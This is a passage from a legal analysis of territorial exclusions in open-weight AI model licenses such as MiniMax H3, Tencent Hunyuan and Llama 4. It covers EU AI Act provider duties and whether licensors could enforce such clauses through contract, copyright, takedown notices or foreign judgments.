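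So a Tencent licensee may not have to include the output ban in its client contract. That would not help a studio that knew the poster was for the Paris metro, because the studio has promised not to permit violations by others. It might help a studio that sold a picture to an image library without knowing where buyers would use it.

If the studio makes the same clip through MiniMax's API, the H3 license doesn't apply, so the studio can show the clip in Paris. Because viewers couldn't tell the two clips apart, Atlas Cloud, which sells API access, sensibly recommends recording the model, date and applicable terms for each clip. The API has a disadvantage for secret campaigns, because MiniMax's platform terms let the company use customers' inputs and clips to improve its services.

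A clip on a public website is harder to judge than one on a Paris billboard. Tencent doesn't define "display", and MiniMax uses the same word. The word could refer to where the studio uploads the clip, where it advertises, or every country where somebody can watch the clip. If it means the last of these, the studio would have to block visitors from all the excluded regions.

This reading seems too broad, because both companies encourage licensees to publish a blog post about their work with the model. A post about a video or image model would normally include examples, and people in Paris could see them. MiniMax and Tencent probably didn't mean to encourage a violation of their own licenses. It would make more sense for the ban to cover only audiences the studio deliberately targets, but neither company wrote that limit into it. The studio would take a small risk with a portfolio page and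 a much larger one with paid advertising in France.

### A university lab in Seoul

A lab in South Korea may use Llama 4 and, going by the quoted clause, Pangu Pro MoE, because Meta and Huawei exclude only the EU. To download Llama 4 from Meta's Hugging Face page, a researcher has to log in and provide a full legal name, date of birth and organization.

The lab may not use H3 or HunyuanImage 3.0, even for teaching or research that earns no money. But a university can complete MiniMax's application form more easily than a hobbyist can, because it has a legal name to enter.

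Working with a lab in Tokyo would solve only part of the problem. The Japanese researchers could run H3 and measure, for example, how often characters' hands have the wrong number of fingers. They could send those numbers to Seoul, assuming that statistics about clips don't count as "results" of the model, which the license also covers. But they could not show the clips at a seminar there. A commenter asked MiniMax about posting research outputs, and the wording suggests that people in excluded territories need a license for that.

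If the Korean lab worked with a lab in Munich, the Korean lab could use Llama 4 but the German lab could not. Neither could use H3 at home. A joint project that needed to run and show the same model in both cities would have to choose a model other than these two or get permission.

### A Berlin resident with a server in Singapore

A Berlin resident who rents a server in Singapore still has no license for Llama 4, because the exclusion depends on where the user lives. Huawei's clause probably also excludes them from using Pangu Pro MoE, because it covers indirect access within the EU.

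The result for H3 and HunyuanImage 3.0 depends on what counts as the place of use. The copying and computing happen in Singapore, where both licenses grant rights, but the person giving the instructions is in Germany. MiniMax and Tencent don't mention indirect use in their bans, so the user can reasonably argue that running the model is allowed.

That argument fails once the user watches the clip in Berlin, because both companies prohibit displaying outputs there. The user could in theory send the clip to a client in Japan without watching it, but no editor would want to work that way. Tencent also declares that its agreement does not apply in the EU, so it is doubtful that a user who accepted it in Berlin has any agreement that could grant rights in Singapore.

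The server might get past a download block even where the license gives no permission. Hugging Face's *Gated models* describes an optional setting that blocks EU users by IP address, and a rented server in Singapore would normally have a Singapore address. *gated*, a test page by Hugging Face employee CharlieBoyer, pairs this setting with the Llama 4 license. Meta blocked EU visitors from downloading Llama 3.2, so it may have done the same for Llama 4, but the test page doesn't prove it.

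### What is new in the H3 license

Most of the H3 exclusion already existed in Tencent's licenses, including the place test, the ban on outputs and three of the four excluded territories. Tencent also already had special terms for large companies, with the limit set at 100 million monthly users for HunyuanImage 3.0.

The exclusion of the United States is new among prominent open-weight models. Of the five users, it matters most to the Texas company, which could have used H3 at home if MiniMax had adopted Tencent's list of excluded regions. Because of it, the Singapore studio has to keep its H3 advertisement out of New York as well as Paris.

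MiniMax's reason for that exclusion is new too. Meta, Tencent and Huawei don't appear to have cited a specific lawsuit for theirs.

The open offer of separate licenses goes further than Meta's case-by-case review of emailed requests. A separate license could give the Texas company and the Seoul lab permission they would otherwise be refused.

But MiniMax addresses the offer to people and organizations based in the excluded territories, while its ban depends on where the use takes place. The Singapore studio needs permission to show its advertisement in Paris, yet it isn't based in any of the four territories. Its more obvious route is a paid license from Comfy, which covers client work and is available globally. The studio would still need to confirm that the contract allows it to show the advertisement in France.

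## Does excluding the EU change who must comply with the AI Act?

Excluding the EU can change who must comply. If a developer clearly keeps its model out of the EU and another company sells a product there that contains the model, the European Commission treats the seller as the model's provider. But MiniMax sells access to H3 in the EU through its API, so it probably has a provider's duties regardless of what its license for the weights permits.

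### What a provider has to do

Under the AI Act, a provider is whoever develops a general-purpose AI model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. It makes no difference whether the provider charges for the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists these duties:

- Keep technical documentation on the model's architecture, training, data, computing resources and energy use, and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, on request.
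- Give companies that want to build the model into their own products enough information to understand its capabilities and limits.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect owners' decisions to opt out of data mining.
- Publish a summary of the training content.
- Appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing the model on the market there, if the provider is based elsewhere.

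*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the summary is meant to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data.

These duties mostly involve documenting the model and its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk (presumed when training uses more than 10²⁵ calculations) must also evaluate the models and reduce the risks.

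### When the duties and fines began

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change these dates. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. It postponed the rules for many high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53* reports that negotiators decided in May to keep the enforcement timeline for general-purpose models.

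MiniMax published the H3 weights just as fines under the Act became possible, and it mentions in its Q&A that enforcement has started. The timing is weak evidence of a motive, because the Commission can also fine providers over models they offer through an API.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit would apply to MiniMax, since 3% of its 2025 revenue is about $2.4 million. The Commission can also require a provider to recall a model from the market. MiniMax could do this with its API but not with downloaded weights.

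The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their consent. This ban could matter more for a video model than the documentation duties. A company may not place a system on the EU market if it is intended to generate such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has no reasonable safeguards against it. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, the new bans apply from 2 December 2026.

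Companies must account for foreseeable attempts to bypass their safeguards without significant technical changes. This is much harder with open weights, because users can delete a filter. The EU does consider a system's release strategy, including open-source release, when assessing what a company should do after someone bypasses the safeguards. It is also unclear whether downloadable weights count as an AI system or only as a component of one. Still, the ban is a more specific reason for caution than the "regulatory evolution" MiniMax cited.

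### Whether H3 is a general-purpose AI model

The *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how the European Commission interprets the Act. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them (paragraph 9).

In paragraph 17, the Commission gives two criteria for a general-purpose AI model. Its training took more than 10²³ calculations, and it can generate language, images from text or video from text. H3 meets the second. MiniMax doesn't appear to have published how much computing it used to train H3, but the rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter per token gives an idea of how much training data would take a 33-billion-parameter model to the threshold:

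10²³ ÷ (6 × 33 × 10⁹) ≈ 5 × 10¹¹ tokens

That is about 500 billion tokens. H3 very likely exceeds this threshold, because MiniMax trained its language model M3 on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, and even short videos contain many tokens. H3 seems less likely to have reached the threshold for systemic risk, which would have required about 50 trillion tokens.

The criteria have exceptions for models that can do only a narrow range of tasks (paragraph 20). H3 probably doesn't qualify, since it can make clips of almost anything from text, pictures, video or sound.

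The Commission lists a music generator that works from prompts and lyrics as one example of a narrow model. By that standard, MiniMax's Music 3.0 would not be a general-purpose AI model, which might help explain why its license apparently has no territorial clause. But MiniMax also let people in the EU use the weights of its general-purpose model M3, so the Act's duties can't be the only consideration.

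### How a model gets onto the EU market

A developer places a model on the EU market when it first makes the model available there in the course of a commercial activity (paragraph 49). The developer's location doesn't matter, because Article 2 of the Act also covers providers outside the EU. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article as amended.

The Commission's examples in paragraph 53 include offering a model through an API, uploading it to a public repository for direct download, and building it into an app. A developer that uploads a model to someone else's repository is still the provider (paragraph 51), so Hugging Face doesn't become the provider of H3 by hosting it.

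The Commission doesn't explain whether a public download counts if the license forbids use in the EU. MiniMax could argue that it doesn't, because the Act's definition refers to supplying a model "for distribution or use on the Union market". But anyone in Paris can download H3. Meta tried to block such downloads of Llama 3.2 with a location check, and MiniMax has not. A location check would make MiniMax's argument much stronger.

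### The rule on excluding the EU

Paragraphs 58 and 59 cover a developer that supplies a model to a company outside the EU, which then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU. The sale places both the model and the product on the EU market. The developer is normally the model's provider, even if it has never dealt with a European customer.

A company that sells a product in the EU that contains the model becomes the model's provider if the developer has excluded the model's distribution and use on the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover building the model into products for that market. The law firm Freshfields reads the rule the same way.

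The exclusion therefore moves the duties to another company. The Commission says it wants every general-purpose model used in the EU to comply with the Act. A court might not accept the Commission's rule, though, because its footnote cites only the Act's general definition of making a model available.

The H3 license seems to meet the Commission's test, since its ban on distributing the model in the EU would also cover distributing it inside a product. But people in the EU can apply to MiniMax for a license or apparently buy one from Comfy, so the Commission could argue that the exclusion is not unequivocal. MiniMax could reasonably answer that the exclusion applies to everyone without a separate license.

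Meta's Llama 4 clause almost certainly fails the test, because Meta lets companies based outside the EU sell products containing the model in the EU. When they do, Meta is still the provider of Llama 4.

Tencent's exclusion is much closer to what the Commission describes, since it bans both distribution and use in the EU. But Tencent first used such a clause in December 2024, seven months before the Commission published the guidelines, so it can't have written that clause in response to them.

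### A Canadian editing tool sold in France

Suppose a company in Toronto downloads H3, builds it into a video editor and sells the editor in France. Suppose also, for now, that MiniMax doesn't offer H3 through an API.

The sale places H3 on the EU market. If MiniMax's exclusion is clear enough, the Canadian company is the provider of both the editor and the model inside it. It would need an authorised representative in the EU, a copyright policy, a public summary of H3's training content and documentation of how MiniMax trained the model. It would have little chance of producing the summary or documentation properly, because MiniMax has the information and no obvious duty to share it with a company that is breaking its license.

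A company that follows the license won't sell the editor in France, so the Commission's rule mainly affects companies that ignore the license or don't notice the exclusion.

The Commission is more lenient toward companies that modify a model. Under its guidelines, they become providers only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original (paragraph 63), and they then have to document only what they changed (paragraph 68). The guidelines contain no similar limit for companies that become providers because of an exclusion. The Canadian company could therefore have to document all of H3 without having retrained any of it.

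The company also has duties as the provider of the editor, which is an AI system. According to the law firm Cobalt, the Act's transparency rules for AI systems have applied since 2 August 2026. These rules include a requirement to mark AI-generated video. The ban on non-consensual intimate material also applies to the editor. MiniMax's exclusion does not change these duties.

The company could avoid breaking the license by getting MiniMax's permission to sell in France. But MiniMax would then have agreed to the use of H3 in the EU, so it could hardly claim to have excluded that use, and it would presumably be the model's provider again. If so, each license MiniMax grants for the EU weakens the legal protection it gets from the exclusion.

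### Why the API matters

MiniMax offers H3 through an API in the EU, which counts as placing the model on the market there under the Commission's guidelines and the Act's recitals. If H3 is a general-purpose AI model, MiniMax is therefore its provider in the EU even if nobody there downloads the weights.

MiniMax would have difficulty arguing that the API and the weights are different models, even though the API includes two modules that it hadn't released in August. Under the Commission's broad definition, whatever a provider develops from the same large initial training run remains the same model (paragraph 23). H3-Base generates the original clip in both cases.

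It is less clear how the API affects the Canadian company. There are two plausible readings:

- MiniMax has already placed H3 on the EU market, so it is the provider everywhere in the EU. The Canadian company is responsible only for its editor. This fits the Act's definition, under which only the first supply counts as placing a model on the market.
- The exclusion applies separately to the weights. MiniMax is the provider of the H3 that it runs on its servers, and the Canadian company is the provider of the copy in its editor. This fits the purpose of paragraph 59, because MiniMax didn't agree to the use of that copy in the EU.

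The Commission doesn't discuss a developer that offers a model through an API but excludes the EU from the license for its weights. The first reading seems somewhat stronger, but MiniMax has duties under either one.

The exclusion also saves MiniMax little work. Offering the API requires the same copyright policy, training summary and representative as releasing the weights would, and most of the same technical documentation. These duties therefore don't explain the exclusion well. It is more plausible that MiniMax excluded the EU because it can't recall the weights once people have their own copies, which also makes the ban on intimate material harder to comply with.

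### Why H3 doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to keep technical documentation, prepare information for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training (paragraphs 73 and 75). This exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

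To qualify as free and open-source under the Act, a license must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model (paragraph 78). People in the excluded territories can in practice access H3, but the license doesn't let them use, modify or distribute it. The Commission allows developers to verify users for safety reasons, but not to discriminate unfairly against people, for example because of their country of origin (paragraph 79).

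In paragraph 84, the Commission accepts some safety restrictions, but only those that target applications or domains that pose a significant risk. Even if MiniMax described the territorial clause as a safety measure, it would be too broad to qualify, because it bans every use of H3 in the EU, including low-risk ones such as making a cartoon for a school project.

Even without the territorial clause, H3 would not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption, because its license has a $20 million revenue threshold. The Commission regards offering a model free up to a certain scale and charging above it as a way of making money from the model (paragraph 86), which rules out the exemption.

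Under paragraph 88, a developer may offer optional paid services alongside a model that is free for everyone. MiniMax could therefore have released H3 under Apache 2.0, kept selling API access and been exempt from three of the five duties, provided H3 doesn't pose a systemic risk. By choosing a more restrictive license, it gave up that exemption, which would have been useful for the API.

### What MiniMax filed for M3

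MiniMax has already gone through much of this process for M3. M3's non-commercial license doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption either, so MiniMax needed an authorised representative. MiniMax's *M3-the Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), dated 22 July, names Prighter GmbH in that role.

MiniMax reports that it trained M3 on text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours of video. Some of the material came from its own web crawler, which it says follows website owners' opt-outs from AI training. The company also used data from people's interactions with its other products.

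MiniMax seems to have completed the summary late. In its template, the Commission tells providers to complete it before they place a model on the market, but MiniMax gives 1 June as the date for M3 and labels the July document version 1.0. It finished the document 11 days before the Commission could start issuing fines.

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, assessed the summary in August. The lab's *Minimax M3* (2026) gave MiniMax a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. MiniMax had described the websites it crawled only in general terms, such as "legal and government resources", instead of listing them. A film studio would learn almost nothing from these descriptions about whether MiniMax had copied its trailers.

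There seems to be no equivalent summary for H3. On 1 August, the day after the launch, MiniMax's *Terms & Policy* page linked only to M3's. If H3 is a general-purpose AI model and was already available in the EU through the API, MiniMax should have published a summary by then. It may have been late again or decided that H3 doesn't meet the definition. It also has a reason to be reluctant, because Disney and the other studios suing it would scrutinize a description of H3's training videos.

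MiniMax also states in the M3 summary that it has signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures that providers can follow to show compliance with the Act. Seven weeks later, in early September, neither MiniMax nor Nanonoble was listed as a signatory in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission warns that new signatories may not appear immediately, so MiniMax's signature may have been awaiting confirmation. MiniMax may instead have ticked the wrong box, since the form asks about the Code in a question about respecting copyright opt-outs.

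If MiniMax hasn't signed, it can still comply by other means, but it has to explain to the AI Office how its own measures meet the Act's requirements. It can also expect more requests for information than a company that has signed (paragraph 95).

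## Could a licensor enforce a territorial clause in court?

A licensor could probably enforce a territorial clause against only a few users. It needs either a property right in the weights or a contract with the user, and both are doubtful when someone in an excluded territory downloads the files from an open page. The easiest target would be a company that clearly accepted the license, used the model commercially where the license forbids it and has assets within a court's reach. As of early December 2026, no lawsuit or takedown notice enforcing a territorial clause on open weights was publicly known.

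### Whether anyone owns the weights

A property right would help a licensor most, because it applies to everyone, including people who never saw the license. Copyright is the obvious candidate. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that US copyright law probably doesn't protect most weights, for two reasons:

- **Authorship.** US copyright requires a human author. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the individual numbers. The US Copyright Office compares prompting an image generator to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, which doesn't make the client the author. Henderson and Lemley think that developers' control over each weight is at least as remote.
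- **Function.** Copyright doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation. Weights are arguably just that, since they are the numbers a computer uses to turn an input into an output.

The best counterargument compares weights to object code, the ones and zeros of a finished computer program. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), a US appeals court held that copying object code can infringe copyright even though people can't read it, and downloading H3 also copies the whole file. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is translated from a program that people wrote, whereas nobody wrote a readable version of the weights. This is a real difference, but courts haven't settled whether it matters. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also reports no settled precedent and considers copyright in weights unlikely.

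MiniMax could argue instead that the weights are a protected compilation of its training material. US law protects a compilation only if someone selected or arranged its contents creatively, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that automated collection and filtering are enough. The argument would also be risky for MiniMax because Hollywood studios are suing it over its training. Rights holders already benefit from the idea that weights store training data, since a Munich court held in November 2025 that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics.

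Copyright in the code that MiniMax published with H3 is more secure than copyright in the weights, but less useful, because users can run the weights in other software, such as ComfyUI, without copying that code.

Copyright is national, so MiniMax could win this point in one excluded territory and lose it in another. The license's choice of Hong Kong law governs the contract and doesn't decide whether German copyright exists in the weights. Outside the United States, the position is roughly as follows:

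- EU law requires the author's own intellectual creation, which means free and creative choices by a person. The doubt about machine-made numbers is much the same as in the United States.
- South Korean law defines a work as a creation that expresses human thoughts or emotions, which seems no easier to satisfy.
- British law is more promising for MiniMax. If a computer generates a literary work without a human author, the author in law is whoever made the necessary arrangements. MiniMax would still have to show that weights are an original literary work, a category that includes computer programs. The government has also consulted on abolishing this rule.

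Hong Kong has a rule like the British one. It applies to copying in Hong Kong, however, where the H3 license already permits use.

### Database rights, trade secrets and unfair competition

The EU gives a separate right to people who invest substantially in a database. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) suggests that weights could qualify as a database of numbers, which would avoid the authorship problem because this right protects investment. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2004, in a dispute over horse-racing data, that the investment must go into collecting existing data, not creating new data. Training creates the weights, so the cost of training may not count.

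The EU database right belongs only to makers from the EU, unless the EU has agreed to extend it to another country. A MiniMax company in Singapore or Shanghai therefore doesn't qualify, and neither would Tencent or Huawei if their Chinese companies made the models. The UK has limited its own version to British makers since 2021.

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner keeps secret. MiniMax gave up that protection for H3's weights when it let anyone download them. Henderson and Lemley note that a trade secret claim over widely shared material would depend on an enforceable promise of secrecy, but MiniMax allows licensees to pass the weights on. MiniMax could still claim trade secrets in H3-Context-IR, the module it kept on its servers.

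Chinese courts have found another way to protect model parameters, through unfair competition law. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court decided a dispute between Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, and the company behind the camera app B612 Kaji. Both apps had an effect that turned people into cartoon characters, and the models behind the two effects were nearly identical. The court treated the structure and parameters of Douyin's model as a competitive interest built up through investment, and held that the rival's copying was unfair competition.

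The ruling shows that a developer can win without relying on copyright, but it would be hard to use against someone who downloaded H3. Douyin hadn't invited the public to copy its model, whereas MiniMax offers H3 for download. MiniMax would have to argue that copying the same files from the same page was fair in Tokyo but unfair in Paris. The ruling also concerned competition in China, and H3's license doesn't exclude China.

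### Clicking "accept" and downloading from an open page

A contract can restrict the use of something that nobody owns, but it binds only those who agreed to it. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) describes contracts as a workaround for what copyright leaves unprotected in AI systems.

American courts usually enforce terms that a user has to click to accept, but usually refuse to enforce terms that a website only links to. Some sites put a notice next to the login button saying that anyone who continues accepts the terms. According to Henderson and Lemley, a federal appeals court in 2025 placed such notices between the two in enforceability.

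The facts of *Specht v. Netscape* (2002) closely resemble an open download. Netscape offered a free program on a page where visitors saw the license terms only if they scrolled past the download button. The court held that users who clicked the button hadn't agreed to those terms, because a reasonable person might never have seen them.

MiniMax lets people download H3 without logging in or clicking to accept the license. The model's page names the license, but a developer who downloads the files with a short command may never open that page. MiniMax would therefore need other evidence that the user knew about the terms and went ahead. Its case would be reasonable against a company that displays "MiniMax H3" in its app, because the license requires that credit, but weak against a student who followed a video tutorial.

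Under Tencent's license for Hunyuan3D 2.0, anyone who uses the model accepts the agreement. Because that clause is in the license itself, it does little on its own to bind a user who hasn't seen the license. Meta is in a stronger position with Llama because people must agree to the terms before downloading the models from its official page.

A territorial clause is even harder to enforce against people who get the model from another source. Suppose a studio in Singapore accepts the H3 license and posts the weights on a file-sharing site without the license text, and a designer in Lyon downloads them. MiniMax could sue the studio, because the license requires it to pass on the agreement, but the designer has made no agreement with MiniMax. Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with the license changed or missing.

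Courts have sometimes enforced software terms against people who got the software from an earlier user. Henderson and Lemley doubt this would work for AI, because there may be no property for the terms to attach to.

MiniMax might have a direct claim against its licensees' customers. It requires licensees to bind their own users to the territorial ban, and since 2016 Hong Kong law has let a third party enforce a contract term meant to benefit that party. If a Hong Kong video service put the ban into its terms for MiniMax's benefit, MiniMax could try to enforce it against customers who had accepted those terms.

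In the United States, even a contract that the user clearly accepted may fail. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name, a rule known as preemption. Appeals courts disagree about how this affects contracts:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a ban on commercial use of a database of phone listings, which copyright didn't protect.
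- In 2022 the Second Circuit rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius, whose terms prohibited copying. Google had allegedly copied its transcriptions, but Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court thought it was claiming the same control that copyright gives an owner.

H3's territorial clause resembles the Genius terms because it forbids people to use, reproduce, modify, distribute or display the model, and copyright law already covers all of those acts except use. Henderson and Lemley expect terms against harmful uses to survive more easily, so MiniMax could call the clause a safety measure. But the clause forbids every use in the United States, including harmless ones, so a judge might not accept that description.

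### Jacobsen v. Katzer and MDY v. Blizzard

Even with a valid copyright, MiniMax would have to show that the user infringed it, and breaking a license isn't always infringement. American courts distinguish between conditions, which limit the permission a license grants, and covenants, which are promises by the user. Breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) was about free software for controlling model trains. Robert Jacobsen's license let anyone copy and change the files "provided that" they identified the source and described their changes. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the files in a commercial product without doing so. The trial court treated the requirements as promises and refused to order the company to stop. The appeals court held that the words "provided that" created conditions, so copying the files without meeting them could be copyright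 infringement.

Under *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), breaking a license term can infringe copyright only if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. MDY sold a program called Glider that played the online game World of Warcraft while the customer was away. Blizzard, the game's developer, prohibited such programs in its terms and argued that players who used Glider infringed its copyright. The appeals court held that the prohibition was a covenant and that letting a program play the game didn't violate any of Blizzard's exclusive rights.

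Tencent's clause passes both tests if copyright exists in the weights. Tencent grants rights "for the Territory only" and calls use elsewhere "unlicensed and unauthorized", so the permission doesn't extend outside the Territory. Someone who downloads the model in Berlin also makes a copy, an act that copyright controls. Running the model usually copies the weights again, into the computer's memory.

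A court would probably reach the same result for H3, because its license grants rights only in the Applicable Territory. Enforcing the ban in section V.4 by itself would be less certain, since it is worded as an instruction to the licensee. Meta's Llama clause also limits the rights granted. Huawei's clause is worded as a promise, but its heading would help Huawei argue that it is a condition.

These cases matter more for H3 than for the other models because H3's license is the only one of the four that excludes the United States. *Jacobsen* and *MDY* bear directly on a claim that somebody copied H3 in Chicago, while a court hearing a claim about Hunyuan3D being copied in Berlin would apply German copyright law and its own rules on licenses.

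An American defendant could also accuse MiniMax of copyright misuse, a defense under which courts refuse to enforce a copyright when the owner uses it to gain control that copyright doesn't give. Henderson and Lemley describe the leading case, *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), in which a software license barred the customer from competing for 99 years. MiniMax's license is less restrictive, but it prohibits licensees from using H3 or its outputs to improve any other AI model, which a defendant could present as an attempt to restrain competitors.

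Enforcing the territorial clause depends on MiniMax having copyright in the weights. Open-source licenses are enforceable because users need the copyright owner's permission, and the owner can attach conditions to it. Henderson and Lemley point out that a company without copyright in its weights has no such permission to withhold.

### Licenses that "do not apply" in a region

Tencent states that the Hunyuan3D 2.0 license does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. This could put Tencent in a weaker legal position against a designer in Berlin than against one in Tokyo who has accepted the license. The designer in Berlin has no permission to use the model, but she also hasn't agreed to stay away from it, cover Tencent's legal losses or resolve disputes in Hong Kong.

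Tencent would then have only its ownership rights against her. If German law gives it none, Tencent could not restrict what she does with the model.

Tencent could reply that the notice only means it grants no rights in those places, and that the prohibitions still apply to anyone who uses the model. This reading is possible, especially since section 5(c) explicitly covers use outside the Territory. But courts often interpret unclear standard contracts against the company that wrote them, and Tencent chose the words "does not apply".

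The H3 license might not bind a user who accepts it in Paris. Under Hong Kong law, a promise is normally binding only if the other side gives something in return, and the license gives this user no rights in France. MiniMax could argue that it gave her permission to use H3 whenever she is in Switzerland or Japan. That might be enough, because courts don't usually ask whether the exchange was a good deal.

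A developer could avoid both problems by putting the files in a gated repository and releasing them only to people who separately promise not to use them in the excluded territories. The user would then get access in return for the promise, whether or not the main license applied.

MiniMax has something like a direct agreement only with people who apply for permission. Applicants give their names and MiniMax asks them to commit to safeguards, so it should have no trouble proving what they agreed to. In the excluded territories, a suit for breach of contract would therefore be easiest to bring against the users MiniMax has authorized.

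### The ban on outputs

The ban on showing H3 clips in excluded territories is harder to enforce than the ban on using the weights, because MiniMax claims no rights over the clips. Even if MiniMax changed the license to claim those rights, US law probably wouldn't recognize it as the clips' author. The Copyright Office doesn't treat someone who only writes a prompt as the result's author, and a model's developer does even less to shape a particular clip.

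Under *MDY*, the output ban is a covenant because showing a clip in Berlin doesn't copy or distribute the weights, the only thing MiniMax might own. MiniMax would therefore have only a contract claim against the studio that made the clip.

If a German broadcaster persuaded the studio to ignore the ban, MiniMax could also try to sue the broadcaster for inducing a breach of contract. Under Hong Kong law, MiniMax would have to prove that the broadcaster knew about the ban and meant to bring about the breach. An ordinary advertising client is unlikely to have read the license of the model its agency used.

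MiniMax would have trouble proving a claim against the studio. It would first have to show that the studio used downloaded weights, because it sells the same kind of clip through its API with no territorial limit. The studio's records might settle this, but MiniMax would have to sue before it could demand them.

MiniMax would then have to show what it lost. Henderson and Lemley cite *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), in which the social network X sued a company that collected public posts from its site. The court held that X hadn't shown an injury from the copying, because the posts belonged to its users. A company that disclaims ownership of its users' clips has a similar difficulty. MiniMax could argue that it lost the API fees the studio should have paid, but for a single advertisement those might come to a few dollars.

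The output ban could still have an indirect effect, because Tencent may terminate its license after any breach. If a studio in Singapore showed a picture made with Hunyuan in Paris, Tencent could end the license and treat any later use of the weights as infringement, even in Singapore. That infringement claim would again require copyright in the weights.

### Hong Kong courts and judgments abroad

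The licenses for MiniMax H3 and Tencent's Hunyuan3D 2.0 both send disputes to Hong Kong, and Tencent's makes the courts there the only place to sue. This helps a licensor if the opponent has an office or a bank account in Hong Kong. The licensor of a small company in Texas would have to win in Hong Kong and then ask an American court to enforce the judgment.

No treaty between the United States and Hong Kong covers the enforcement of court judgments. Most American states have similar statutes for enforcing foreign money judgments, but these don't cover orders to stop doing something. In England, the winner has to start a new claim for the debt. EU countries and South Korea apply their own national rules. The Texan company could also argue that it never accepted the license and so never agreed to be sued in Hong Kong, in which case how it downloaded the files would again matter.

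In an earlier license, from February 2026, MiniMax chose Singapore law and arbitration at the Singapore International Arbitration Centre. More than 170 countries, including the United States, the UK, South Korea and every EU member, have joined the New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards with few exceptions. An award from Singapore would therefore be easier to enforce in all four excluded territories than a judgment from Hong Kong, provided the user had agreed to arbitration.

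For a copyright claim, MiniMax could go directly to a court where the copying happened, but it has good reasons not to sue in the United States. The defendant could ask how MiniMax trained H3, which is information the Hollywood studios also want. MiniMax's Shanghai company has also argued that American courts have no power over it, and that position would look inconsistent if a related company sued Americans in the same courts.

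The company that sues must also hold the rights to the model. If engineers at another MiniMax company developed H3, the licensor, Nanonoble, would have to prove that it acquired the rights. This is more complicated for Tencent, because its revised Hunyuan3D 2.0 license defines "Tencent" as whichever companies in the group own the rights, without naming one. A defendant could reasonably ask which company owns the rights and how it obtained them.

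### What a licensor could win

Contract damages normally compensate for a loss, and MiniMax gives H3 away to most users in the permitted territories. If a student in Seoul made a few clips at home, MiniMax would have no loss that a court could measure.

A company that should have bought a commercial license is a better target, because MiniMax could claim the unpaid fee. Comfy, which sells these licenses, publishes no prices, but MiniMax could show the court what similar customers paid. Under English law, which Hong Kong judges often consult, a claimant can sometimes recover the fee that the two sides would have agreed on in advance. In 2018, the UK Supreme Court limited this in *One Step v Morris-Garner* to cases where the breach takes away a valuable asset, such as intellectual property, so MiniMax would again have to prove that it owns such an asset.

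A licensor can suffer harm even when the license is free. In *Jacobsen*, the appeals court recognized that people who give software away can benefit economically, for instance by gaining users, a reputation and improvements from outsiders. That reasoning fits a duty to credit the developer better than a territorial clause, because a French hobbyist who uses H3 and praises it online is giving MiniMax those benefits.

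In the US, a copyright owner can seek statutory damages without proving loss. But the owner generally has to register the work before the infringement starts or within three months of publication, and the Copyright Office doesn't register material without a human author. The maximum for willful infringement is $150,000 per work, and H3 would probably count as one work. A contested case could easily cost more than that.

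MiniMax might care more about getting an order to stop using the model. A court could order a company in Los Angeles to delete its copies of H3 and remove the model from its product. That order wouldn't affect copies held by anyone else, and enforcing similar orders against thousands of individuals would be impractical.

### Takedown notices

A takedown notice is much cheaper than a lawsuit. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects an American website that hosts users' files from liability for their infringement if, among other things, it removes material after a valid complaint. If the uploader sends a counter-notice, the site puts the material back after 10 to 14 business days, unless the copyright owner has sued.

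Hugging Face's *DMCA takedown notice* shows the first part of this procedure in a dispute over a dataset. The company told the uploader that it had to remove access to the files and explained how to send a counter-notice. It didn't decide whether the complaint was right, and the law doesn't require it to. A developer with a doubtful copyright can therefore get files removed as long as nobody objects, although a sender who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing can be liable for damages.

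In 2023, Meta sent notices to sites such as GitHub about unofficial copies of its first Llama model, which had spread beyond the researchers it had approved. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta eventually gave up as the model spread further and people began to contest the notices.

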